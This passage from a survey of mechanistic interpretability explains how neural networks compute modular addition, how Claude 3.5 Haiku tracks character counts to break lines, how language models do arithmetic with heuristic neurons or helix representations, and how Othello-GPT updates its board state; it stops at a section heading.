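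Their evidence is strong for the networks they trained, which had $p = 59$, but it leaves most of the earlier findings in place. Nanda and colleagues measured $\cos w(a+b)$ after the ReLU, where a Pizza also produces it, and their interventions still show that the network depends on it. The new evidence casts doubt on the claim that attention does the essential multiplication. Two heads in Nanda and colleagues' network did compute products, so the network may not have been a pure Pizza for the two corresponding frequencies. The older description is still in use. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) presents the Clock as the known mechanism of their transformer.

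Later work supports Yip and colleagues' account of the neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports one frequency per neuron and doubled phases in a ReLU network with $p = 23$. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from such neurons with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds similar waves in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

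*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all these variants. It compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the candidates. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

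A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but each frequency still narrows down the candidates approximately. Frequency 14 gives high scores to the right answer and to the numbers that are 8, 16 or 24 away from it. Other frequencies favour different groups, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that using a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to give the right answer a clear lead. By their theorem, six random frequencies for $p = 113$ give a lead of more than 0.6 with a probability of at least 90 percent.

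The number of frequencies McCracken and colleagues found in trained transformers grew at this rate, but networks with one hidden layer that read one-hot inputs directly learned all the frequencies, as in the example modulo 7. They don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number.

### A formula but no discrete code

The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a discrete algorithm, and if networks followed it exactly, one could write their intermediate results as whole numbers. This partly happens when the modulus is composite. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes only six positions on the circle, so it stores the remainder after division by 6. McCracken and colleagues found that networks are more likely to learn such frequencies, but often learn only one and combine it with frequencies that do not divide the modulus.

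With a prime modulus, there is no useful place to switch from real numbers to symbols. Before the MLP layer of a Pizza network with $p = 59$, each unordered pair of inputs has its own midpoint. A table of these states would therefore have 1,770 rows and would simply list every pair of inputs with its answer.

After the MLP layer, each frequency ideally has only one point for each possible sum. In Nanda and colleagues' network, neighbouring points on a circle of radius 1 would be 0.056 apart. But the waves leave 2 to 7 percent of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.1 to 0.2, so the points for different sums overlap. Labelling all five frequencies jointly would avoid this, but the label would already be the answer, and the program would again be `(a+b)%113`. A method like MIPS, which converts states to integers before it looks for a formula, would therefore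 find either a lookup table or the formula that defines the task.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found that restricting a network's weights to two or three values didn't make its method easier to interpret either. The restricted networks learned similar Fourier-based methods.

The obstacle here is therefore the kind of program one looks for. The variables are few, and the rule for combining them fits on one line, but that line contains cosines and a comparison of real numbers. To find it, people had to recognize the waves and know the trigonometric identities that connect them. This approach may work less well for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known formula of this kind.

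## Counting characters in a production language model

The modular addition networks learned a single task, so their use of angles might be peculiar to small networks. However, a commercial language model stores ordinary counts in a similar way. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width, such as archived emails, source code and court rulings. To continue such a text, the model must predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit on the line. A person would write:

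```python
if count + len(word) > width:
    newline()
```

Here `count` is the number of characters since the last newline, and `word` includes the space before it. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

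None of the three variables appears in the model's input. Tokens don't show how many characters they contain, only the earlier lines indicate the width, and the model has to predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### A count stored as a position on a curve

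Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among these vectors. Within those dimensions, the vectors lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Gurnee and colleagues call such a curve a feature manifold.

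A linear formula can also predict the count from the residual stream, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This fit is consistent with a helix as well as a numerical encoding, because a helix rises steadily along its axis.

A one-hot encoding of counts from 1 to 150 would need 150 dimensions. Representing the count as a length along a single direction would need only one dimension, but neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. The model's normalization steps would undo much of that separation. If the vectors lie along a curve instead, they can all have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay distinguishable.

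The curve also makes it possible for an attention head to compare two counts with a dot product.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, on a separate curve from the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare this width with the current count, and they call them boundary heads. A boundary head's matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between count and width directions from about 0.25 to nearly 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever the width.

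An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the model places a count $i$ on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. A head adds 16 degrees to the count's angle and takes the dot product:

$$\cos\big(2(k - i - 8)^\circ\big).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when eight characters remain, whether the line holds 42 of 50 characters or 92 of 100. With numerical encodings, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and their product doesn't peak at any particular distance from the end. The same problem arises with the target positions in the compressed sorting network.

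One circle gives a very broad peak, with a score that is still 0.91 when 20 characters are left instead of eight. With a second circle that turns 10 degrees per character, the total falls from 2 to 0.41 over the same distance. But the second circle repeats every 36 characters, so the total climbs back to 1.31 when 44 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues observed fainter rebounds of this kind in Haiku, which they call "ringing" and regard as a form of interference. Ringing does little harm here, because the step that turns scores into attention weights favours the highest score.

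The real curve is less regular than a set of circles, but waves describe it well, explaining at most 10 percent less variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions. The curve's shape matters for the rotation, because for most strongly curved arrangements no linear map slides the curve along itself.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most over different ranges. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of three heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced positions. Haiku therefore combines several overlapping measurements where the person's program would compute `width - count`.

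### Deciding whether the word fits

Near its end, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. On a plot with remaining space on one axis and word length on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. The model can therefore decide whether a word fits with a linear formula and a threshold, much like the comparison in the one-line program.

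Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given a random position that needed a newline and a random position that didn't, it ranked the first higher 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's guess of the next word, which may be wrong.

Haiku seems to check only whether its most likely next word fits on the line. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long and add it to the newline's. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two distributions were too different for Haiku to be using that method.

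### An estimate instead of a sum

A person would calculate `count` by adding up the lengths of the tokens, but Haiku estimates it with many attention heads, mostly in the first two layers. For about four tokens after a newline, one head in the first layer attends only to that newline and adds evidence for counts between 5 and 20. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, it adds evidence for a count near 40, the approximate length of eight average tokens. It shifts this estimate down if the tokens are short and up if they are long.

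Other heads do the same over different distances. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97. Classifiers trained to read the count after these early layers have a typical error of about five characters, although later layers sharpen the representation. A program that replaced these heads with an exact sum would hide the errors that their approximations cause.

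Inserting the symbols `@@` into a line can cause one such error. In records of code changes, `@@` marks a place where a new line of code may begin, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the line length, these heads attended to it as well as the newline, and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. The researchers tried 180 two-character insertions, all of which the one-line program would treat alike. Most had only a moderate effect on the model's prediction, and most of the few that seriously disrupted it were code symbols or delimiters.

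How Haiku obtains `width` is less clear. It appears to measure each earlier line with a similar set of heads, but Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it combines those measurements. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones. The researchers also did not determine how it handles words that span several tokens, so both parts of the program are still missing.

### Moving a token along the curve

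The description so far comes largely from averages and weights. To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the six count dimensions to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere.

They also changed the model's count in the aluminum example without changing the text. At three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count, using only the six dimensions. They adjusted the last two tokens together to keep them consistent. This changed whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions for remaining space also changed the newline prediction.

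These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the position along the curve as a count, and the geometry explains the main steps. But the replacement experiments used only one prompt and did not test the rotation directly. Gurnee and colleagues did not replace the boundary heads with an exact rotation rule and measure how often the predictions stayed the same, which is the usual test for a faithful program and the one Huang and colleagues use for their RASP programs.

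### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the analysis on models with public weights. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B all had orderly curves, with three dimensions capturing 94 to 97 percent of the variance. The count was easiest to read in layers 5 to 11, later than in Haiku. Size alone did not determine whether a model learned the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 percent of newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent, a gap T-Tech attributes to differences in training data.

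T-Tech's measurements are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues intervened on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Removing the three main count dimensions sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained the model to place its counts on an ideal helix, without giving it the correct newline positions. This reduced its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the correct newlines reduced it to 4.6.

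The cleaner helix alone does not explain the gain. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell only slightly, to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. A program that included only the ideal helix would miss part of what determines the model's accuracy.

Other quantities may not follow the same pattern. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in three open models. Bracket depth and table columns varied mostly along one dimension, while indentation needed two or three. The size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order.

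Even the bracket result may be weak evidence of counting. In the smallest model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and the vector for depth 0 was far from the rest. Most of the variation could therefore reflect whether a token is inside any brackets. Bassi and Tomar also tested their interventions on classifiers that read the activations, so these tests don't show whether the models use the representations to predict text.

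### Ten variables for one count

Gurnee and colleagues first found the line-breaking mechanism through discrete features. They used a crosscoder with ten million features. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. Ten of the features tracked the character count. Each was active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. In the aluminum example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active after "called".

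Ten features can represent 150 counts because their strengths also carry information. As the count increases, one feature weakens while the next strengthens, so the reconstructed vector moves gradually between their directions. The reconstructed curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the individual features. An error term holds the remaining difference, as with transcoders.

This description is longer because every operation on the count now involves many variables. Suppose there are also ten features for line width. A boundary head's comparison then becomes a sum of up to 100 products, which might begin like this (the coefficients are invented):

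```python
score = 0.6*count_35_55*width_40_60 + 0.3*count_45_65*width_40_60 + ...
```

The geometric description needs one line:

```python
score = dot(rotate(count_curve[i], offset), width_curve[k])
```

Switching to another boundary head means changing the offset in the second version, but potentially all 100 coefficients in the first. The second version is short only because someone has already found a compact description of the two curves.

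Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". In their view, a description in discrete features can be true and still make the computation needlessly hard to understand. But they don't recommend abandoning the features. They first tried to work without them and made little progress, because they did not yet know that the count and the width were separate variables or that the model stored the width only at newlines. The features revealed these variables, and people then had to recognize the curves. Recognizing them took a lot of time even though the quantities were familiar integers, and it would be harder for a concept that nobody knows how to measure.

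The ten count features may also be unusually tidy. Dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's count into similar ranges, although some features also depended on the line width. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied many kinds of curved representation and found a messier pattern. A sparse autoencoder can describe a curve with a small group of features that are active along its whole length, or with separate features for each stretch. Those autoencoders mixed the two and often used several redundant features for the same stretch.

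This makes the longer program harder to edit as well as read. If someone changes `count_35_55` and leaves its neighbours alone, the edit may move the vector off the curve instead of to another count. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why changing single features often has weak or erratic effects. Their method groups features by how often they are active together, and it recovered the known curves in artificial data without labels. They consider such grouping the best option currently available for language models, but unreliable, because many features respond to more than one concept.

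## Arithmetic in language models by many partial rules

Haiku's ten count features turned out to be sections of a single curve, which could be described more briefly than the ten features. Researchers who study arithmetic in language models have also found many parts, but they disagree about whether those parts have a shorter description. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that the parts are separate and that the model relies on a bag of heuristics, with each neuron contributing one partial rule.

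The study covers four models, none with extra training in arithmetic: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of the detail comes from Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and treats every whole number below 1,000 as one token. The problem "226-68=" is therefore four tokens, and the model must produce 158 in a single step, without writing down any digits or carries. With operands from 0 to 300, it gets 97 percent of additions right, 96 percent of subtractions, 84 percent of multiplications and 92 percent of divisions (counting only the whole part of the quotient). GPT-J gets 23 percent of additions and 9 percent of subtractions right.

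### Locating the neurons

To find the components that affect the answer, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a problem such as "21+17=" and recorded its activations. They then ran it on another, such as "226-68=", and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with the recorded one. If this made the second problem's answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, they concluded that the component affected the answer. They used 100 problems per operation, all of which the model could solve.

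Very few attention heads matter. Subtraction needs six and multiplication needs 20, including three that all four operations share. Each of these three copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. The first MLP layer adds information about each number to its token's representation. For instance, one neuron is active for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8. The later MLP layers produce the answer at the equals sign, where a linear classifier can read it reliably only from layer 16 onwards.

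When the researchers replaced everything else in the model with its average activation, the components they had found preserved 96 percent of its performance. They measured performance by how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score of any token. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough, for a total of 3,200 neurons for each operation.

### Sorting neurons by rule

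A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the problem. Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands to see what it responds to, and converted its vector into scores for the number tokens to see its effect on the output. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. One addition neuron in the last layer raises the scores of the numbers from 250 to 259 the most.

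They looked through many such plots and settled on five types of rule.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in an interval | answer between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | first operand leaves 2 on division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the answer has certain digits | answer has 6 as its tens digit |
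| Identical operands | both operands are equal | a subtraction neuron that raises 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to the answer usually raise the scores of suitable answers directly. Neurons that respond to a single operand often don't, and probably pass information to later neurons instead.

An automatic procedure then assigned the labels. For example, about 4,200 subtractions with operands up to 300 have an answer between 150 and 180. To test a neuron for this label, the procedure took the 4,200 problems on which the neuron contributed most to the correct answer. The neuron got the label if at least 60 percent of those problems had answers in that range. The procedure gave 91 percent of the neurons at least one label.

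The labels are only approximate. One subtraction neuron has the label "answer divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it raises most, which include 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types also reflect what people can recognize in a plot. They could see no clear pattern in the unlabelled neurons they inspected.

### Switching rules off

For each rule, the researchers chose 100 problems that it applies to and 100 that it doesn't, then switched off every neuron labeled with that rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on the problems the rule applies to, and by less on the others.

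A drop of 29 points still leaves most answers correct, partly because several rules support each answer and the others can compensate. In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to each problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they examined, from the first with good arithmetic to the last. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

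These experiments are strong evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their labels describe, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because the researchers removed neurons without replacing them with the rules. A model that ran on the rules alone might give quite different answers.

In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Predicting whether the model will be right therefore requires knowing both which rules apply and how strongly each neuron responds, which the labels omit.

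### Adding votes

The problem 226 − 68 illustrates how partial rules can single out one answer. The range rule leaves the 31 numbers from 150 to 180. A hypothetical rule for answers ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178. A second hypothetical rule, for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would leave only 158.

None of these rules requires the full answer. The range follows from the rough sizes of the operands, and the last digit follows from their last digits. The remainder after division by 3 follows from the operands' remainders, 1 and 2. Their difference is −1, which is equivalent to 2 modulo 3.

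The network adds up scores from the rules, whereas a chain of if-statements would discard every number that fails even one test. Suppose the range rule and the last-digit rule each add 1 to the numbers that match them, a fourth rule adds 1 to numbers with 5 as their tens digit, and the remainder rule adds only 0.5. The last column of the table shows the totals if the remainder rule wrongly adds its 0.5 to multiples of 3.

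| Candidate | Range | Last digit | Tens digit | Remainder | Total | Total after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With this mistake, a chain of if-statements would reject every number, because only 158 passes the other three tests. With votes, 158 still wins, but by a smaller margin. It would lose if the mistaken rule added more than 1, so the outcome depends on the rules' strengths as well as the rules themselves.

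### Addition on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a rival account with far fewer parts. The paper studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the time, respectively. It finds that the models store a number $a$ approximately as nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. The paper calls this representation a helix, although it combines a line with four circles instead of one. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

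To test this, researchers gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal representation of that number with its representation of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Substituting a version rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial of the same size raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged performance about as much as removing the whole representation.

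According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds with the Clock method known from modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the trigonometric identities at work in the model, and nobody has yet shown how the MLP layers combine the two helices.

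The line alone would not be accurate enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the stored numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for less than 20 percent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J.

The helix works less well for other operations. It did almost as well as the actual representation when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number. But when the model divided by 5 or multiplied by 1.5, nine dimensions chosen by principal component analysis preserved more of the effect than the helix. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and regard waves as only part of a more complex mechanism.

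### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism between these accounts when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. It uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which acts like an entry in a memorized addition table and supports answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

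When the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for the operands' rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies 1959 + 36. Replacing this feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

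Haiku's answer when asked how it got 95 was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A program based on this explanation would give the right answers, but it would use different steps from the model's.

The two paths also suggest that a poor estimate can make the answer wrong by exactly ten. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, but the nearest to 89 is 85. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is ten too low 46 percent of the time and ten too high 28 percent of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. They found that the model's final scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and below the correct answer also score highly.

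### Where the accounts agree and conflict

For the last digit and the rough size, the accounts probably describe one mechanism at different levels. Three waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 that all peak at 158 add up to 3 for every number ending in 8 and to at most 0.5 for all other whole numbers. A neuron that adds these waves, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero is active only for answers ending in 8, so it follows a last-digit rule using input from the helix. The line and the circle with period 100 can similarly produce a range rule. Anthropic's researchers also regard their two paths as essentially coarse and fine versions of the method that uses the helix.

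Other rules don't fit the helix. All four periods divide 100, so 92 and 192 have the same position on every circle and differ only in their position on the line. But 192 is divisible by 8 and 92 is not. The neuron for answers divisible by 8 must therefore use something outside the helix, or its label is wrong. Rules about remainders on division by 3 have the same problem. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described with these waves either.

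The disagreement may partly reflect the choice of models. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark with GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum explained activations at the final position less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models they studied. They think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLP layers multiply two sets of activations. A direct test would be to replace some of the labelled neurons in one model with rules and others with waves, and compare the answers.

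Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how three Llama-3 models do arithmetic in equations, word problems and Python code. The same small group of neurons was important in all three formats, and the neurons generally kept the same types of rule. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. A program extracted from equations might therefore also apply to word problems. But copying the activations would work whether the neurons encoded the answer through rules or through waves, so the result doesn't show which account is correct.

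Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums in Qwen3-4B, which writes its answer one digit at a time. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The correct carry is the whole part, 1, so the first digit is 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 with some noise and then rounds down. A little noise doesn't change the carry here, but in another sum it could turn 0.98 into 1.02 and make the digit one too high. In sums of three ten-digit numbers, the errors were concentrated where the value to be rounded was close to a whole number, as this account predicts.

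This result supports a continuous estimate underlying the digits, similar to Haiku's rough path. It is weaker evidence about the rules, because the analysis concentrated on the last layer, after most of the neurons' computation.

Earlier results summarized in *Close enough?* (2026) also mix the two descriptions. Zhou and colleagues found that MLP layers use low-frequency waves to estimate the size of an answer, while attention layers use high-frequency waves for remainders. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed sine waves, which is hard to explain if the waves are incidental.

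### What the extracted program would look like

With one line per neuron, the bag of rules for subtraction in Llama3-8B would take 3,200 lines, plus some for the first layer and the attention heads. A lookup table for operands up to 300 would need about 45,000 rows, leaving out negative answers. So the rules are shorter than the table but vastly longer than `a-b`, unless they share some more compact description. A typical line might be (with an invented strength):

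```python
if 150 <= a - b <= 180:
    score[150:181] += 0.8
```

The condition contains `a - b`, so a program made of such lines would have to subtract before it could apply its rules. The label describes when the neuron is active, but not how its activation is computed from the two operands. A faithful program would have to derive each condition from facts such as the operands' rough sizes and last digits, and for most of the 3,200 neurons nobody has worked out how.

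Its accuracy is also unknown, because Nikankin and colleagues did not run the rules in isolation. The nearest measurement comes from the helix account. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, and averaged out the rest. The model still completed 80 percent of the prompts. They then replaced each selected neuron's input with a formula made of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, which kept about 75 percent of that performance. This suggests the formulas get around 60 percent of the prompts right, compared with the 90 percent match that Huang and colleagues require. Each formula has 27 fitted constants, so the program would contain about 124,000 of them. It also takes $a+b$ as an input, so it is circular in the same way as the rules.

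A reader of the 3,200 rules could still see that the model does not carry digits, and that range rules cover fixed intervals, so there is no reason to expect correct answers far outside them. The reader could not predict individual mistakes without knowing how strong each rule is. A program written with features would not be much shorter than one written with neurons. Anthropic's graph for 36 + 59 is small enough to follow, but in a smaller model the researchers counted 2,931 features that were prominent across all sums of two numbers below 100.

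The most useful program for a person would probably be a coarser one, based on the two paths in Haiku:

```python
rough = estimate(a, b)
last = LAST_DIGIT[a % 10][b % 10]
answer = min(range(last, 200, 10), key=lambda n: abs(n - rough))
```

The second line looks up the last digit in a 100-entry table, and the third picks the number with that last digit nearest to the estimate. This program has no carrying step and predicts errors of exactly ten whenever the estimate is too far off. But it leaves `estimate` undefined, and none of these studies gives a short formula that reproduces a model's estimates, including the wrong ones.

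## Local rules in a network trained on Othello

Nobody knows whether the thousands of arithmetic rules in language models follow from a shorter description, partly because nobody knows what it would look like. The board game Othello makes the question easier because its rules fit into a few lines of code. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs on the central squares. A move is legal if the new disc traps a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

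Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a transformer with eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They trained it on 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. It had to predict each move from the earlier moves alone, without being given the board or the rules. Its top-scoring move is illegal only about once in 10,000 positions. However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent by move 58, near the end of the game.

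### Reading the board from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some property can be read from them. For Othello-GPT, they train one probe per square. Each probe multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with three rows, which gives one score for each state the square can be in, and picks the state with the highest score.

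Li and colleagues labelled the squares black, white or empty, and their linear probes got more than 20 percent wrong. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with 26.2 percent on an untrained network, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the colour labels with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move, and kept "empty". With these labels, linear probes were more than 99 percent accurate by layer 4.

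Some of this accuracy is possible without tracking which discs have been flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a baseline that records who placed each disc but never flips any got roughly 80 percent of the squares right. The linear probe got 98.6 percent right, which closes 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The network also uses the board information that the probes read. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited one or more squares in the activations, and the network then predicted the legal moves for the edited board with almost no errors. They tuned the strength of the edit separately for each position, which makes the result look somewhat better. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the probe directions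 at layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Probe accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which is chance, so there seems to be no second linear copy of the board.

All this applies to the network trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues found that a version trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that leads to the same board.

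### The loop a person would write

A person would compute the board like this:

```python
for move in moves:
    board[move] = player
    for step in DIRECTIONS:
        for square in trapped(board, move, step, player):
            board[square] = player
    player = next_player(board, player)
```

The outer loop runs up to 60 times, and each pass needs the board from the previous one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't carry out these passes one after another.

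In a 2024 interim report, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues concluded that the network probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, each tied to a small part of the board. They called this their best guess and said they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

### A rule about one column

They traced one rule in detail in an accompanying note, *How OthelloGPT Computes If a Cell Is Mine or Yours*. It concerns neuron 421 in layer 1. On their board, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line below A4, which is on the edge. The rule is roughly the following, with `s` for the strength of the update:

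```python
if last_move == "A4" and "B4" in moves and "C4" in moves:
    for square in ("B4", "C4", "D4"):
        theirs[square] += s
```

The opponent has just played A4, so any discs that the move flipped now belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't check D4, presumably because D4 is one of the four central squares and always holds a disc.

The researchers also worked out how the network checks B4. One neuron in layer 0 is active when a player has just moved to A4, and it raises the activation of neuron 421. Another neuron in layer 0 lowers that activation if B4 is still empty. Three attention heads switch off this second neuron when B4 appears earlier in the move list. The researchers did not trace the check on C4.

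The rule ignores colour, so it can be wrong. In 50 games that included the move A4, the column below did not fully flip in 13. In six of these, B4 or C4 was empty and neuron 421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron still pushed them towards "theirs". The network identified the correct owner later in these games, but always by layer 4.

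Even when the rule is right, it accounts for only part of the change in how the network represents a square. In the game where the researchers first noticed the rule, the network's representation of C4 changed from ambiguous to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. The rule accounted for 20 to 25 percent of that change, and two other neurons that also update several squares in the column contributed a further 30 percent of the direct effect from that MLP layer. In many games, the probes' readings for a square go up and down over the first few layers. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always correct.

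### Neurons for legal moves

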